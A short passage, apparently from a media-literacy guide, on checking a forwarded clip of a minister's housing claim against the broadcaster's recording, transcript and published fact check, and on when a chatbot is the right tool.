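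Sometimes a person needs both kinds of tool. Suppose that the morning after the debate, a friend forwards a ten-second clip in which the minister appears to claim to have built "two million homes". The viewer has to find out whether the minister said it and whether it is true. A detector may miss a small edit, but the broadcaster's recording and timed transcript show that the minister said "two hundred thousand", and the published check covers that claim. The chatbot is again the right tool for finding out whether the viewer's own council built any of those homes. When replying to the friend, the viewer should link to the broadcaster's check instead of pasting the chatbot's answer, so that everyone in the group can see the same evidence.
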